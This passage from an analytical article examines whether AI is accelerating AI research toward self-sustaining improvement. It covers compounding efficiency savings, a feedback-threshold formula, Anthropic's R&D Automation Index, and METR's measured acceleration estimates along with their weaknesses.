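The third claim has some support. Opus 5's lead in AI4AI-Bench suggests that more capable models write better candidates. Models have also become much better at carrying out experiments. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from their code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum within 15 months. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one. The attempt to train Qwen on its own research results raised the average quality of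 its ideas without clearly improving the best ones.

Whether the fourth claim holds depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### What a saving of 1% adds up to

If every round of search cuts the cost of training by 1%, the cost after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ times the original, so halving it takes 69 rounds. The total saving is very sensitive to whether the cut stays at 1% per round.

| Each saving, compared with the last | Rounds to halve the cost | Eventual saving |
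|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller | never | 9.5% |
| 1% smaller | 117 | 63% |
| the same | 69 | no limit short of 100% |
| 10% larger | 22 | no limit short of 100% |

Savings from a single component, such as the kernel in Gemini's training, must eventually shrink. To keep saving 1% a round, the search has to keep finding new things to improve.

People have improved training much faster than this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The time therefore halved about every nine months. To keep up with that pace through savings of 1%, a laboratory would have to complete a round every four days. (The estimate is for a small, old model, and progress on frontier models may differ.)

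A saving of 1% also barely improves the model that runs the next search. If the laboratory uses the saving to train that model for 1% longer, Qiu and colleagues' estimate implies a loss about 0.06% lower. Such a model seems unlikely to be noticeably better at inventing algorithms.

### How strong must the feedback be?

Cunningham and colleagues turn the argument into a formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capabilities take half as much computation to train. Progress keeps accelerating without extra researchers or computing power if

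(direct effect of A on progress) + (effect of A on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on progress) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Progress here means the absolute increase in A per year. The threshold is 1 because if A doubles, that increase must also double to keep the percentage growth the same.

Suppose the left side adds up to 0.8. When A doubles, yearly progress is multiplied by 2^0.8, or 1.74, so percentage growth falls by 13%, even though the feedback makes research faster than it would otherwise be. If the total is 1.1 instead, percentage growth rises by 7% with each doubling of A, and the process accelerates by itself.

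The direct effect is usually well below 1, because earlier discoveries leave harder problems. AI has to supply the rest, and a shortage of other research inputs can weaken its contribution. The most relevant one here is computing power for experiments. If a model writes ten times as many good candidates but the laboratory can test only twice as many, most of them will have to wait to be tested.

To apply the formula, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15% gain. They conclude that the loop is not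 yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger and could sustain itself in the near future.

The 9% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers. METR criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately. If engineers overestimate the help they get, the true figure is below 9%.

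### Measurements from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to level 4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

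The index measures who does the work, not how fast research moves. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this kind of limit when human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

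METR studied the speed itself, with 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

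Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. After allowing for problems with the index, METR puts the overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

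| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | measures share of work, not speed |
| Growth in benchmark scores, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | based on easily checked tasks |
| METR's range for the acceleration | 1.3 to 3 times | key evidence is secret |
| Staff estimates of their own speed, October 2026 | 12 times | informal polls |
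| Productivity gain per index point | 9%, against a threshold of 15% | relies on reported gains |

The staff estimates may be consistent with METR's figure. If AI made just over half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go twice as fast. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

A twofold acceleration also doesn't mean that the loop has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires progress to accelerate while staff and computing power stay constant. METR found that computing power did not grow faster than before, but it may still have grown. AI help could also have doubled the pace once without being strong enough to keep raising it.

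Readers of METR's report disagree about what comes next. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR said it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the study and has no confidence in this conclusion, which makes the conclusion a weak basis for such a short forecast. thezvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

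Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal by saying that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He also says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, which gives no comparable measurement.

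The published figures also don't show how much of the acceleration came from new losses or update rules. Most of it could have come from faster coding, debugging and analysis. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help settle this, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company and what share of technical advances AI produces. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.
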